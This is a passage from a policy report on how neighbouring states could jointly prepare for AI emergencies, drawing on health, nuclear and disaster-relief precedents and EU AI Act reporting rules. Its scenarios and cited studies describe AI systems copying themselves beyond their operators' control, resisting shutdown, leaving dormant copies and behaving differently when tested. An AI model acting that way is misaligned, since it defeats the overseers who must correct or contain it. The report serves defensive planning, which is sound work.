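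The survey also found that 95% of focal points received monitoring data from health agencies but only 6% received any from energy agencies, even though the rules cover chemical and radiological emergencies as well as disease. An AI contact point in a digital ministry could similarly have good links to software companies but none to electricity grid operators.

COVID-19 showed that notification does not guarantee a joint response. After WHO declared an emergency in January 2020, governments responded in very different ways, from China's strict quarantines to Sweden's reliance on voluntary restraint. Chatham House calls the result improvisation and blames weak institutions, disputes about the virus's origin, distrust of experts and the pursuit of national interests. WHO had no means of enforcement. Better notification rules would not have fixed most of these problems, and a dispute over the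 origin of an AI attack could be at least as bitter.

### Neighbours along the Mekong

The Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance network is closer to what a group of small states could build for AI. *Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance (MBDS)* (Phommasack, Jiraphongsa and colleagues, 2013) traces the network to 2001, when the health ministers of Cambodia, China, Laos, Myanmar, Thailand and Vietnam set it up, with China taking part through two southern provinces. Its main working units are pairs of health offices on opposite sides of a border crossing. They exchange reports daily on cholera, SARS and other fast-moving threats, weekly on dengue and measles, and monthly on malaria. Rapid response teams from both sides can then investigate an outbreak together.

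In February 2007 the network dealt with the first human case of H5N1 bird flu in Laos. The patient entered a hospital in Vientiane on 15 February and moved to one in Nong Khai, Thailand, two days later. On 19 February the Lao team told the Thai provincial health office about the transfer. The two teams began a joint investigation the next day and took samples, and a Thai laboratory found the virus on 21 February. The Lao government announced the case on 27 February.

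Two days passed between the patient crossing the border and the notice, which is slow for bird flu and would be far too slow for a cyberattack. The teams then investigated quickly, without any formal document or agreement covering their work. Phommasack and colleagues credit the trust that officials had built over years of meetings, and recall that members had struggled to share outbreak information in the network's first three years. They may be right, but several of them were officials of the member states or worked for the foundation that funded the network. It also mattered that the patient was already in a Thai hospital, which left Laos little to hide, and that Laos needed a laboratory.

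Other studies show the network working less smoothly. Moore and Dausey (2015), in *Local cross-border disease surveillance and control*, surveyed 15 managers from 12 of the 20 border sites active at the time. All of them kept a list of contacts across the border, and 79% had joined a cross-border investigation. But only 57% had attended a meeting with another site in the previous six months, and they rated their coordination with counterparts at 2.9 out of 4, well below the rating they gave their use of computers. Managers who answer a voluntary survey are probably the keener ones, so the average site may have been worse.

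The quality of the information was also a problem. *Data quality and timeliness of outbreak reporting system among countries* (Lawpoolsri, Kaewkungwal and colleagues, 2018) examined 2,087 outbreaks that four of the members recorded between 2010 and 2015. Reporting, response and public announcement typically came 1 to 15 days after the first patient's symptoms began, depending on the country and the disease. The countries also defined outbreaks differently. A typical outbreak in Vietnam had one or two cases, while outbreaks of food poisoning and diarrhoea elsewhere often had 10 to 20. The governments agreed beforehand that nobody should compare their figures. Agreeing on a shared definition of an AI incident will take some time, since these neighbours could not agree on a definition of an outbreak after more than a decade of cooperation.

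The Rockefeller Foundation provided the network's core support from 1998 to 2012, which fits Arce and Sandler's point that outside money avoids free-riding. Because of this support, the network's record provides little evidence about whether the six governments would have paid for it themselves.

### Disaster relief in Europe and Southeast Asia

The Union Civil Protection Mechanism has been the European Union's system for sending help, such as pumps, doctors and masks, since 2001. A government that cannot cope sends a request to the Emergency Response Coordination Centre in Brussels, which is staffed around the clock. The centre passes the request to all participating states, and each decides whether to offer anything. The government in need chooses from the offers, the donors send their teams or equipment, and the EU can pay part of the transport costs, commonly up to 75%.

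States do not have to offer help when another state requests it through the mechanism. In late February 2020 Italy asked for face masks, and no member state sent any. France and Germany soon restricted their own exports of protective equipment. The request went out promptly to every participant, as designed, but all of them expected to need the same masks. The five states that share a response team in the probability example would face the same problem if a single model failed in all of them, because they would all need the team at once.

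The EU had already begun to address this problem in 2019, when it created rescEU, a reserve of equipment, initially firefighting aircraft, that the EU pays for and member states host. On 19 March 2020 the Commission added a medical stockpile. The first masks from it reached Italy and other countries in early May, more than two months after Italy's request. A common reserve spares countries from waiting for neighbours to donate supplies, but only if it is stocked before prices soar and factories run out. For an AI emergency, it might hold spare transformers, generators and clean computers. Skilled engineers are harder to keep in reserve than equipment, but states could pay for a team on standby.

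Southeast Asia's arrangements give more weight to consent. The ASEAN Agreement on Disaster Management and Emergency Response (AADMER) dates from 2005 and has been in force since 2009. Members say in advance which people and equipment they might lend. An affected state can ask another member for help directly or go through the AHA Centre, which opened in Jakarta in 2011. Help arrives only if the affected state agrees, and that state directs the work on its territory.

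Cyclone Nargis shows why a government's consent matters. It struck Myanmar on 2 May 2008, before the agreement was in force, and killed at least 138,000 people. The military government at first kept most foreign relief workers out, and ASEAN helped to negotiate wider access. Phommasack and colleagues describe a Thai team of doctors, psychologists and environmental specialists from the Mekong network and the Thai Red Cross that worked about 46 miles from the worst-hit area. The team watched for epidemics and found only a few respiratory illnesses. Phommasack and colleagues doubt the team could have made the trip if the network had not already built relationships. This is plausible, since a suspicious government is more likely to admit people it knows.

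The AHA Centre faced a large test in September 2018, when an earthquake and tsunami killed more than 4,000 people around the city of Palu in Indonesia. The government waited about three days to accept international help, then limited it to a list of needs that included transport aircraft, generators and tents. The AHA Centre sent an assessment team and helped match foreign offers to the list. This approach spared Indonesia large amounts of unsuitable aid, and the country has a capable disaster agency to direct the help it accepts. A smaller state with weaker agencies could benefit less from the same three-day delay.

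Both bodies define a disaster by its effects, so a blackout with an AI cause could in principle come before either.

### Why some arrangements worked better than others

Legal force explains little about whether states shared information. No one admitted releasing the ruthenium despite a binding treaty, while Lao and Thai officials traced a dangerous virus together with no written agreement for the investigation. What the reporting state stood to gain seems more important. Laos got a laboratory result, and countries that submit radiation readings get everyone else's, but whoever released the ruthenium could expect only blame for admitting it. A regional AI arrangement would therefore do well to offer immediate help to a state that reports, such as engineers or a technical analysis, and to ask members not to impose trade restrictions in response to a first warning.

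Automatic triggers help with a different problem, which is that officials who want to report may first have to persuade their superiors. If an outage in two countries is notifiable under the rules, the official can send the message and cite the rule. A treaty deadline isn't enough to remove the need for approval, since 40% of health focal points still need clearance. Governments also have to give the contact point authority to send a first notice alone, perhaps marked as unconfirmed.

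Exercises may be necessary for a quick response, but they don't guarantee one, and the evidence for them is less clear than their advocates suggest. The Mekong countries held pandemic exercises in each country in 2006 and a joint one with 85 participants in March 2007, and Phommasack and colleagues report better communication and trust afterwards. Nuclear exercises are far bigger, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Romania hosting nuclear emergency exercise* (2025) describes one that lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries. But ECURIE's rules had required regular tests for two decades when Slovenia sent out the wrong form. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* still found a need to strengthen how states carry out the arrangements for notification and assistance.

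Requiring the affected state's consent slows help down, but few governments would sign an agreement without that requirement. States can reduce the delay by settling some details in advance, such as which foreign engineers may enter a control room and which systems they may touch. Indonesia did something similar after its disaster by listing what it needed.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

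Swedish scientists could recognise a reactor accident from an air filter because nuclear fission leaves a characteristic mix of substances. An AI-assisted attack on a grid leaves nothing so distinctive. Engineers in B can measure the collapse in their supply precisely and still not know whether an AI model was involved. The best evidence may be logs of the attackers' conversations with the model, stored on a company's servers abroad. In this respect the ruthenium release is a better guide to AI than Chernobyl, since everyone could see its effects but nobody outside could inspect the likely source.

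Open-weight models are a partial exception. Experts in a neighbouring country can download and test them, much as a laboratory tests a virus sample. They can learn what a model can do this way, but not who used it.

Nuclear and AI incidents also differ in who has to make the first report. In 2008 the operator of the Krško nuclear plant reported to the Slovenian regulator, which reported to the European Commission. Each had a legal duty to the body above it or authority over the one below. The first report of an AI incident would usually have to come from a developer outside the region, so members can promise each other only to share what they observe themselves and what the developer tells them, by choice or because some other law requires it.

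Malicious software can also spread faster than nuclear fallout. Fallout from Chernobyl took about a day to reach Sweden. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked users out of their files, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to Chatham House. Health rules allow 24 hours for notification, and a notice sent at that deadline would have been nearly useless. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. An independent researcher ended the spread that evening by buying an internet domain name. This is encouraging for informal networks, but the researcher could examine the malicious code directly, which outsiders cannot do with a model that runs on its developer's servers.

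AI also lacks a common scale for rating the severity of incidents. The Krško leak was rated zero within a day, so governments across Europe knew they had no cause for alarm. Mengesha considers this kind of shared vocabulary one of the IAEA's main contributions, and gives the example of an AI model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Officials could reasonably call that either a near miss or the start of a catastrophe.

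Finally, these cases are few, and they are biased towards those that somebody, often a participant, wrote up. An outbreak that two provincial health officers stop with a phone call leaves little trace, and so does one that a ministry successfully hides. We also cannot know whether the Lao and Thai teams would have cooperated in February 2007 without the Mekong network. The failures are therefore firmer evidence than the successes. One smooth investigation cannot show what made it smooth, but one undeclared release is enough to show that states can ignore a binding duty to notify, and one unanswered request shows that a system of voluntary offers can fail to produce help.

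## What experts propose for joint contingency plans

Slovenia's nuclear alert went wrong because it was sent on the wrong form, and many health offices that report outbreaks had to wait for approval before sending a warning. A joint contingency plan lets states deal with such problems before an emergency. But nearly all expert proposals for AI emergencies are for a single government, the AI companies or the whole world, so a group of neighbouring states has to adapt them.

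### Four design studies

In a RAND study of loss of control, Somani and colleagues applied ideas from emergency preparedness to each stage of an incident. Detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Companies' published safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalating problems. Firewalls and malware scanners may fail to contain a system that has already gained control of significant resources. The recommendations, mostly for developers and national governments, include a shared definition of loss of control, better tracking of computing power and protection for whistleblowers.

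Mengesha draws on theory and on the record of nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure. The main proposal is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance for each one. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had committed. The authority would then check the plans for gaps and overlaps. Mengesha thinks a global registry is unrealistic while states distrust each other, and suggests starting with one country, a pair of allies or one industry. Adapting the proposal to a region would require few changes.

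*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House report, uses desk research and expert interviews to compare three crises: the financial crash of 2007–08, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19. It concludes that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. It therefore recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, which states draft in calm times and adopt when a crisis creates the political will. The model is the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which was ready years before governments agreed to it in 2016. That example shows that an existing draft can speed up a treaty, but not that it would help governments stop an emergency such as a blackout. The report is mainly about how a crisis could lead to global rules, although many of the tools it proposes would help during the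 crisis itself.

Zhang and colleagues studied frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to particular precautions if its models reach a given level of dangerous capability. They reviewed Chinese regulations, compared them with European and American ones, and concluded that such policies fit the first two of China's four phases of emergency management, prevention and monitoring. The other two phases, response and recovery, need other measures, such as cutting off a model's access to computing power and investigating afterwards without assigning blame.

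The four studies overlap a good deal, but Mengesha cites the RAND study, as do Zhang and colleagues, so the agreement is weaker support than four independent findings would be. Design work can reveal missing or conflicting parts in a plan, but it can't show whether a duty officer would send an embarrassing warning at three in the morning, or how much harm the warning would prevent. The studies also give governments little help in estimating what a plan would cost.

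### Scenarios and contacts

A joint plan can start with a handful of scenarios. Each should describe what people would notice, because nobody may know at first that AI is involved. Besides the grid attack, the scenarios might include a faulty model that halts payments in two countries, an outbreak engineered with a model's help, and an AI system that keeps copying itself to new servers after its operator tries to shut it down. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) similarly used three scenarios, including loss of control, in an early study of the US government's preparedness.

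Each state would then show the others how it intends to respond, as in Mengesha's registry. A's engineers might plan to cut the lines to B as soon as they see malicious commands, while B's hospitals count on power from A for the first six hours. Each plan makes sense by itself, and the conflict becomes obvious only when someone reads both.

Mengesha also recommends testing plans against hundreds of possible futures instead of relying on a single forecast. That is a lot of work for one small state, but several states could share it.

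Each state needs a technical contact who can read a log file and a political contact who can reach a minister. Chatham House recommends both, citing the experts who exchanged information during WannaCry and the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It also recommends giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, because they already work with developers. A state without an institute could arrange to use a neighbour's.

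The contact list should include companies. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) notes that most of the developers, data centre operators and AI experts that Australia would need in a crisis do not know its emergency system. This is probably true of other countries. Five neighbouring countries could introduce themselves to a developer more easily together than one at a time.

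### Who can declare an emergency

Chatham House proposes that a government define in advance the conditions under which its emergency powers take effect automatically. The proposal is for individual states and is harder to apply to several, because few governments would let a neighbour activate emergency powers in their territory.

One proposal is to separate alerts from emergencies. Any state could issue an alert, which would oblige the others only to check their own systems and keep staff on duty. A joint emergency could begin only if two states reported signs of the same attack, and each government would still use its own powers at home.

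The earlier five-state example shows why the two steps need different rules. If one state's report is enough, the group detects 83% of attacks on the first day but responds to a false alarm on almost 10% of quiet days. If two states have to report, false alarms fall to about 0.4% of quiet days, but the group detects only 47% of attacks on the first day. The looser rule is therefore better for minor precautions, and the stricter one for measures that could shut a port or a bank.

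The triggers should be as concrete as possible. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people who wanted to avoid a disaster stopped contributing when they did not know where the danger began. With a precise trigger, each government knows when the others are supposed to act, even if none of them knows where the real danger begins. Outages and disconnected services are fairly easy to define, but policymakers still lack a shared, usable understanding of loss of control, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a graded scale on which corrective measures no longer work at the highest level. States that used it would have to declare an emergency at a lower level, while those measures could still work.

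Tests have exposed problems with escalation triggers that look sound on paper, so states should expect to revise theirs.

### Actions to authorise in advance

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes two kinds of containment. Accidents need circuit breakers, which act automatically and are quick to reset, like the trading halts stock exchanges use when prices crash. An AI system that is resisting control calls for deliberate steps of increasing severity, because it may adapt to each one. The framework is meant for national and global use, and nobody has tried it in a real loss-of-control incident. But the distinction is useful for neighbouring countries, which can agree on circuit breaker settings years in advance and leave the harsher steps to ministers.

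Isolating a network is usually the quickest measure, and the operator can often do it alone. But one state may protect itself by cutting a line that another needs. The states should agree on which connections an operator may cut without asking, which require a call first, and how much warning hospitals on the other side should get.

Suspending an AI service is a job for the regulator or the organisation that uses it, though companies sometimes act quickly themselves. Zhang and colleagues recall that Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024 after problems with its output. No essential service depended on that feature, but suspending a model that schedules power plants is safe only if the operator can still work manually.

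When the developer or data centre is abroad, the states can only request a shutdown and make the request easy to grant. They could agree on a standard request that identifies the model and the suspicious accounts, summarises the evidence, names the official responsible and says how long the suspension should last. They should also use it to ask the developer to preserve its logs. The states should normally ask for a few accounts to be suspended first, since that is a much smaller request than shutting down a model that millions of people use.

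They also have to agree on when to reconnect. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat would expose everyone to it again, and that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on other machines. In the grid case, A's operator would be under great pressure to restore power by morning. Someone outside the company should confirm that the backups are clean before the lines to B and C reopen.

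### Help, public statements and recovery

Chatham House makes the proposal that comes closest to being regional. It wants the international network of AI safety institutes to host cross-border rapid-response teams, and suggests that these could build on existing trust within groups such as ASEAN and the EU. Trust among the members of such groups varies, and a country may accept medical help from a neighbour long before it lets that neighbour's engineers into its power stations.

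*Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that international bodies dealing with chemical and biological weapons could pool experts, rapid-response funding, tools and data from their members. A region could do the same on a smaller scale. The states would need to agree early on who pays the team and who is liable for any damage it causes. They would also need to ensure that its members already hold security clearances the host accepts, because a team that has to wait three weeks for clearance will miss the emergency.

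False information can make any of these crises worse. A centre at the Alan Turing Institute has warned that people are using AI to spread falsehoods and incite violence after terrorist attacks and other incidents (reported in Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). In the blackout, a fake video of B's energy minister blaming A could do serious damage before either government replied.

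The three governments could prepare a short first statement that covers what has failed, what people should do and when the next update will come. Each would publish the same text so that people could check one source against another. Radio stations would need it too, since many phones would soon run out of battery. The statement should leave out any guess about who is responsible, because B's citizens need to know whether the water is safe well before they need to know who the attackers were. Chatham House sees value in governments naming an attacker together, as the UK and the EU did with Russia over a cyber threat in December 2024, but it also notes that competing accounts of the origin of COVID-19 fed conspiracy theories.

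Recovery includes finding out what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend investigations that don't assign blame. People who fear punishment are less likely to describe their mistakes. Avoiding blame is harder between states, since one may owe another compensation. The states could keep a technical review separate from any compensation claim and agree that nobody may use the review as evidence in the claim. They could then base their next exercise on the review's findings.

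### Sharing information without spreading the danger

Companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, according to Chatham House. The rest is spread among operators and agencies that are used to different secrecy rules. The table shows one way neighbouring countries might divide this information.

| Who holds it | What they know | What neighbours need | What to restrict |
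|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Account activity, conversation logs, test results | The model and version, an outline of the misuse, the available fix | Personal data, ways around the model's safeguards |
| Power, bank or hospital operator | When and how systems failed | The time, the symptoms and the software affected | Network diagrams, weaknesses still open |
| CERT | Malicious code and traces of the attack | Signs to search for, repair instructions | Working attack code |
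| Health authority | Patient reports, laboratory results | Symptoms, places affected, the right test | Patients' names, methods of making the agent |
| Intelligence service | Who may be responsible, and how it knows | How likely the threat is, probable targets | Sources and methods |

A recipient can usually protect itself with the third column alone. To block an attack, B's engineers need to know which software to repair and which traces to look for. They don't need the attackers' conversation with the model, which might teach a reader how to repeat the attack. Similarly, a hospital needs to know the symptoms a biological agent causes and how to test for it, but not how to make it.

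*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines how far joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose secrets or give a rival a chance to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be among the safer areas. Testing models for chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities is riskier, because it can involve sensitive national security information. The paper's best precedent is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Research is slower than crisis warning, but neighbours who don't trust each other could follow the same principle by sharing protective measures first.

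CERTs already use the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely a message may be shared. Red messages are for the named recipients only. Recipients can share amber messages with those in their organisation and its clients who need to know, and green messages with their wider professional community. Clear messages are public. A regional plan could use the same colours for AI warnings, so officials wouldn't have to learn a new scheme. The plan should also specify when a message changes colour. A warning about a weakness might be red until most operators have installed the fix, then green, and clear a month later.

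Mengesha likewise favours tiered access, in which many people could see the scenarios but only those who need an organisation's detailed plans could see them. Officials in European exercises considered whether to share threat intelligence only with a small trusted group or more widely, even with possible adversaries, according to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

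Getting companies to take part depends partly on incentives. According to Zhang and colleagues, six large American firms, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but this doesn't directly give a foreign energy ministry any information. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but those reports go to authorities there.

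States have more influence as customers. Mengesha suggests that the quality of a company's crisis plan could affect its eligibility for government contracts, or that companies could post a bond that they would lose if they fail to act as promised. Five small governments could put the same clause in all their AI contracts, requiring companies to have a contact available at all hours, give warning within a fixed number of hours and preserve logs. In return, the governments should promise not to treat a first warning as an admission of fault and to keep it from the company's competitors.

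Incident records also have to remain usable when one organisation passes them to another. *Physical AI* (2026) calls for common incident categories, compatible event records and reliable identification of the models involved. If one state records the model as "the chatbot" and another records a version number, investigators may never establish that both had the same problem.

### Connecting the plan to national arrangements

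A regional plan relies on national agencies to carry it out, and few of them are ready. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border notification and joint exercises were also among the weakest areas. The assessment may have missed secret plans, but neighbouring countries could not rely on those unless they had been told about them.

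In February 2026, The Strategist called China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. The national emergency plan that names AI security is general, and a separate technical guide gives companies the details. China's cybersecurity standards committee adopted the guide on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. Zhang and colleagues report that the guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and gives measures for all four emergency phases. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) adds that the levels depend partly on the importance of the affected services and data and on the size of business losses.

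The scheme gives officials a shared vocabulary, but Zhang and colleagues think China's current rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems and only a little with catastrophes. Neighbouring countries could also rate the severity of the same incident differently, since a service that matters little in a large economy may process most payments in a small one.

China has already used its existing agencies to deal with a smaller AI risk. In early 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. The national CERT warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government offices. The speed of this response is encouraging, but the authorities were directing organisations under their own control, which is much easier than persuading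 another country to act.

The Chinese approach may spread through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards. In August 2026, China's industry ministry and others submitted draft guidelines to the ITU on managing generative AI incidents, titled *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026). If the draft becomes a standard, neighbouring countries could adopt its categories instead of negotiating their own.

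The Australian Government defines a crisis broadly enough to include events caused by technology, and its National AI Plan puts AI incidents under the general crisis framework. But the framework assigns leadership by type of hazard, and AI is not on the list. The nearest type is a cyber incident, which affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. The Strategist objects that a model that helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of these, so the cybersecurity minister might end up leading the wrong people with the wrong instructions. It recommends a separate AI crisis plan within the framework.

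The United States has similar gaps. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that the federal AI Action Plan did not fully settle who has the authority to act. The Future Society's *AI security policy* argues that "reporting is not response", because no federal plan covers what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold.

Mengesha argues that compatible procedures are a more realistic aim for neighbouring states than uniform ones. For each scenario, a short annex could name each state's lead agency, the agency's legal powers, and the national alert level that corresponds to a regional alert. If a state had no lead agency for AI incidents, its neighbours would then learn this before an incident occurred.

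### One warning, two states

Suppose a foreign developer notices on a Monday morning that several accounts have used its model to study the control software that A and B both run. It contacts A's AI regulator, the only office it deals with in the region.

The regulator understands the model but has no authority over the grid. The law may also allow it to use a company's confidential information only for supervising that company. In that case, the regulator cannot pass the warning on unless the law has an exception for threats to life or essential services.

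If there is an exception, the regulator calls A's CERT, which recognises the software and can tell the grid operator what to look for. In many countries a CERT can advise a private operator but not give it orders. The CERT may also hesitate. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) points out that a major cyber incident can look much like an ordinary one in its early stages. Under a regional trigger that covers any credible warning about shared grid software, the CERT could alert B while still checking.

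A's civil protection agency needs time to move generators, but nothing has failed yet, and the agency's powers may begin only when the government declares a disaster. In a federation, the warning must also reach state or regional governments. Australia's states and territories, for example, are the first responders to incidents on their territory, according to the Australian Government. Each additional office that receives the warning makes a leak more likely, so each should get only the information it needs for its task.

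The defence ministry then learns from an ally's intelligence service who is probably behind the accounts. Services often share such information on the condition that nobody passes it on without their consent. If an official adds the suspect's name to the technical warning, the whole message becomes secret and cannot go to B. A's alliance may also expect the government to consult its partners before telling outsiders about a hostile act. Some ministers may suspect that B's own government is involved.

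The remedy is to send the technical warning first, separately from the secret part, which can follow later or not at all. If the regulator, the CERT, civil protection and the defence ministry all have to approve the message, and each does so on the same day with probability 0.9, it leaves A that day with probability 0.9^4, or 0.66. If the CERT can send the technical warning as soon as it hears from the regulator, the probability is 0.9^2, or 0.81.

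B's point of contact passes the message to B's CERT, which tells the grid operator what to repair. B's regulator asks the developer whether any of the accounts are in B, and its civil protection agency checks the hospital generators. B's defence ministry, however, may suspect that A's warning is a trick to make B take its systems offline. A call between engineers in the two CERTs can help to settle this. The ministry may also have promised to share threat information with an ally that A distrusts. The message should therefore state whether B may pass it on, because A will send much less next time if it learns that its warning reached a government it distrusts.

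### Objections to joint plans

Plans go out of date, especially when the most capable models change every few months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation after which one participant, Peter Huang, remarked that no plan existed for any of the crises and that a comprehensive one seemed impossible. He is probably right about a comprehensive plan, but he also found such exercises valuable as a starting point. Much of a joint plan does not depend on the model. An engineer restarting a grid needs the same phone numbers, legal permissions and transformers whichever AI system the attackers used. States can give the parts that do depend on the model an expiry date, so that technical instructions lapse after six months unless somebody has checked them.

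An old plan may be worse than none if officials trust it too much. Mengesha acknowledges that a registry could create false confidence, and that organisations might file impressive plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out. A surprise call to the contact number at night would expose some of these problems with little effort.

States also lack leverage over foreign developers. Wilkinson and colleagues describe regulators that have neither the computing power nor the legal authority to examine a company's models. Voluntary promises may not last. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty companies committed to publishing safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues report that eight had not done so by December 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone.

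A plan that depends on a developer's cooperation is fragile, so the states should write one that works without it. In the grid case, they could still isolate substations, restore clean backups and send C's crew, but they would not get the logs and might lose the chance to stop the attackers from trying again elsewhere. Acting without the developer would be much less effective against an AI system that is spreading through foreign data centres, where local measures may only delay the harm.

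Governments could abuse emergency powers. A minister who can suspend online services to stop a runaway AI system can also suspend them to silence critics, and the public would find it difficult to check a claim that an AI system is out of control. Existing law does not always separate these uses clearly. China's national emergency plan, for instance, also covers large protests, Chinascope reports. Chatham House proposes making emergency powers subject to courts, public scrutiny and strict transparency rules, while still letting governments demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions.

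Each emergency power should cover a specific action, such as disconnecting a named system, and lapse after perhaps 72 hours unless a court or parliament renews it. A joint plan can add a check that a national plan lacks, because a second state has to see signs of the same emergency before the neighbours act together. That check does little if both governments want to silence the same critics, so each state should remain free to refuse a request to suspend a service and, once the danger has passed, should publish every request it received.

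## The European Union's rules and crisis bodies

The European Union has stronger legal powers over AI than any other regional body. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the European market, wherever those companies are based. A developer in California therefore has duties to the EU that it does not have to the three states on the shared power grid. The EU also has several crisis bodies, but it set them up to handle cyberattacks, floods and epidemics rather than AI.

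The Commission has been able to enforce the most relevant rules only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

### What companies have to report

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The 2026 amendments did not change this definition. Because it includes indirect causes, it could cover a model that only wrote the code used in an attack. However, the requirement that infrastructure disruption be irreversible narrows the definition, since most networks are eventually restored.

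The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its own definitions of AI incidents in May 2024 (Karathanasis, 2024, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*). In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) aims to align incident monitoring under the AI Act with the OECD's framework wherever possible. This could help neighbouring countries outside the Union, which may find it easier to adopt an international definition than a European law.

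The Act places one set of reporting duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, which are systems in uses it singles out, such as the safety components of a power grid or the sorting of emergency calls. Providers must report an incident to the authorities of the state where it happened, within two days for a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days in most other cases. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date this duty took effect.

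The duty to report failures of high-risk AI systems currently applies to almost nothing. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They will apply from December 2027 to listed uses such as power grids, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a city bought an AI tool for its emergency call centre in 2026, the maker might not have to report a failure to anyone for four years.

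The duties that matter most for frontier AI already apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that the harm they cause could spread at scale across the Union. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The provider must also notify the Commission of such a model, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

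"Without undue delay" could mean almost anything. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns it into days.

| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
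| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, not from when the harm occurred. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to trigger the duty to report. The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model, what the company has done and what it recommends that the authorities do. The root cause analysis can come later. The company updates its report at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and files a final one within 60 days of its resolution. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

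These deadlines suit a regulator that wants to learn from accidents, but they are too slow for a warning system. The Code has no counterpart to California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life. A company that catches someone preparing an attack on a hospital and closes the account may have no serious incident to report. The Code treats near misses mainly as background. A company includes patterns of near misses in its incident reports, and it has to revise its safety report on a model if near misses seriously undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. It then sends the revision to the AI Office within five business days of completing it.

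The Code is also voluntary. A company that does not sign it must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying with the Act, and Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. It is unclear how far the rules cover models that a company has not released, so a dangerous internal model could be covered by neither the Act nor the Code. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, while signatories of the Code promise to track and report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

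### The AI Office's powers and staff

Companies had these duties for a year before the Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026. That day, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator. The Commission's formal powers support that description. According to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), if a provider breaks the rules on systemic risk, the Commission can demand information and access to the model, require the company to reduce a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and ultimately have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents of 2026.

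A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. This is the closest thing in the Act to an escalation trigger, but it does not require anyone outside the Commission to act.

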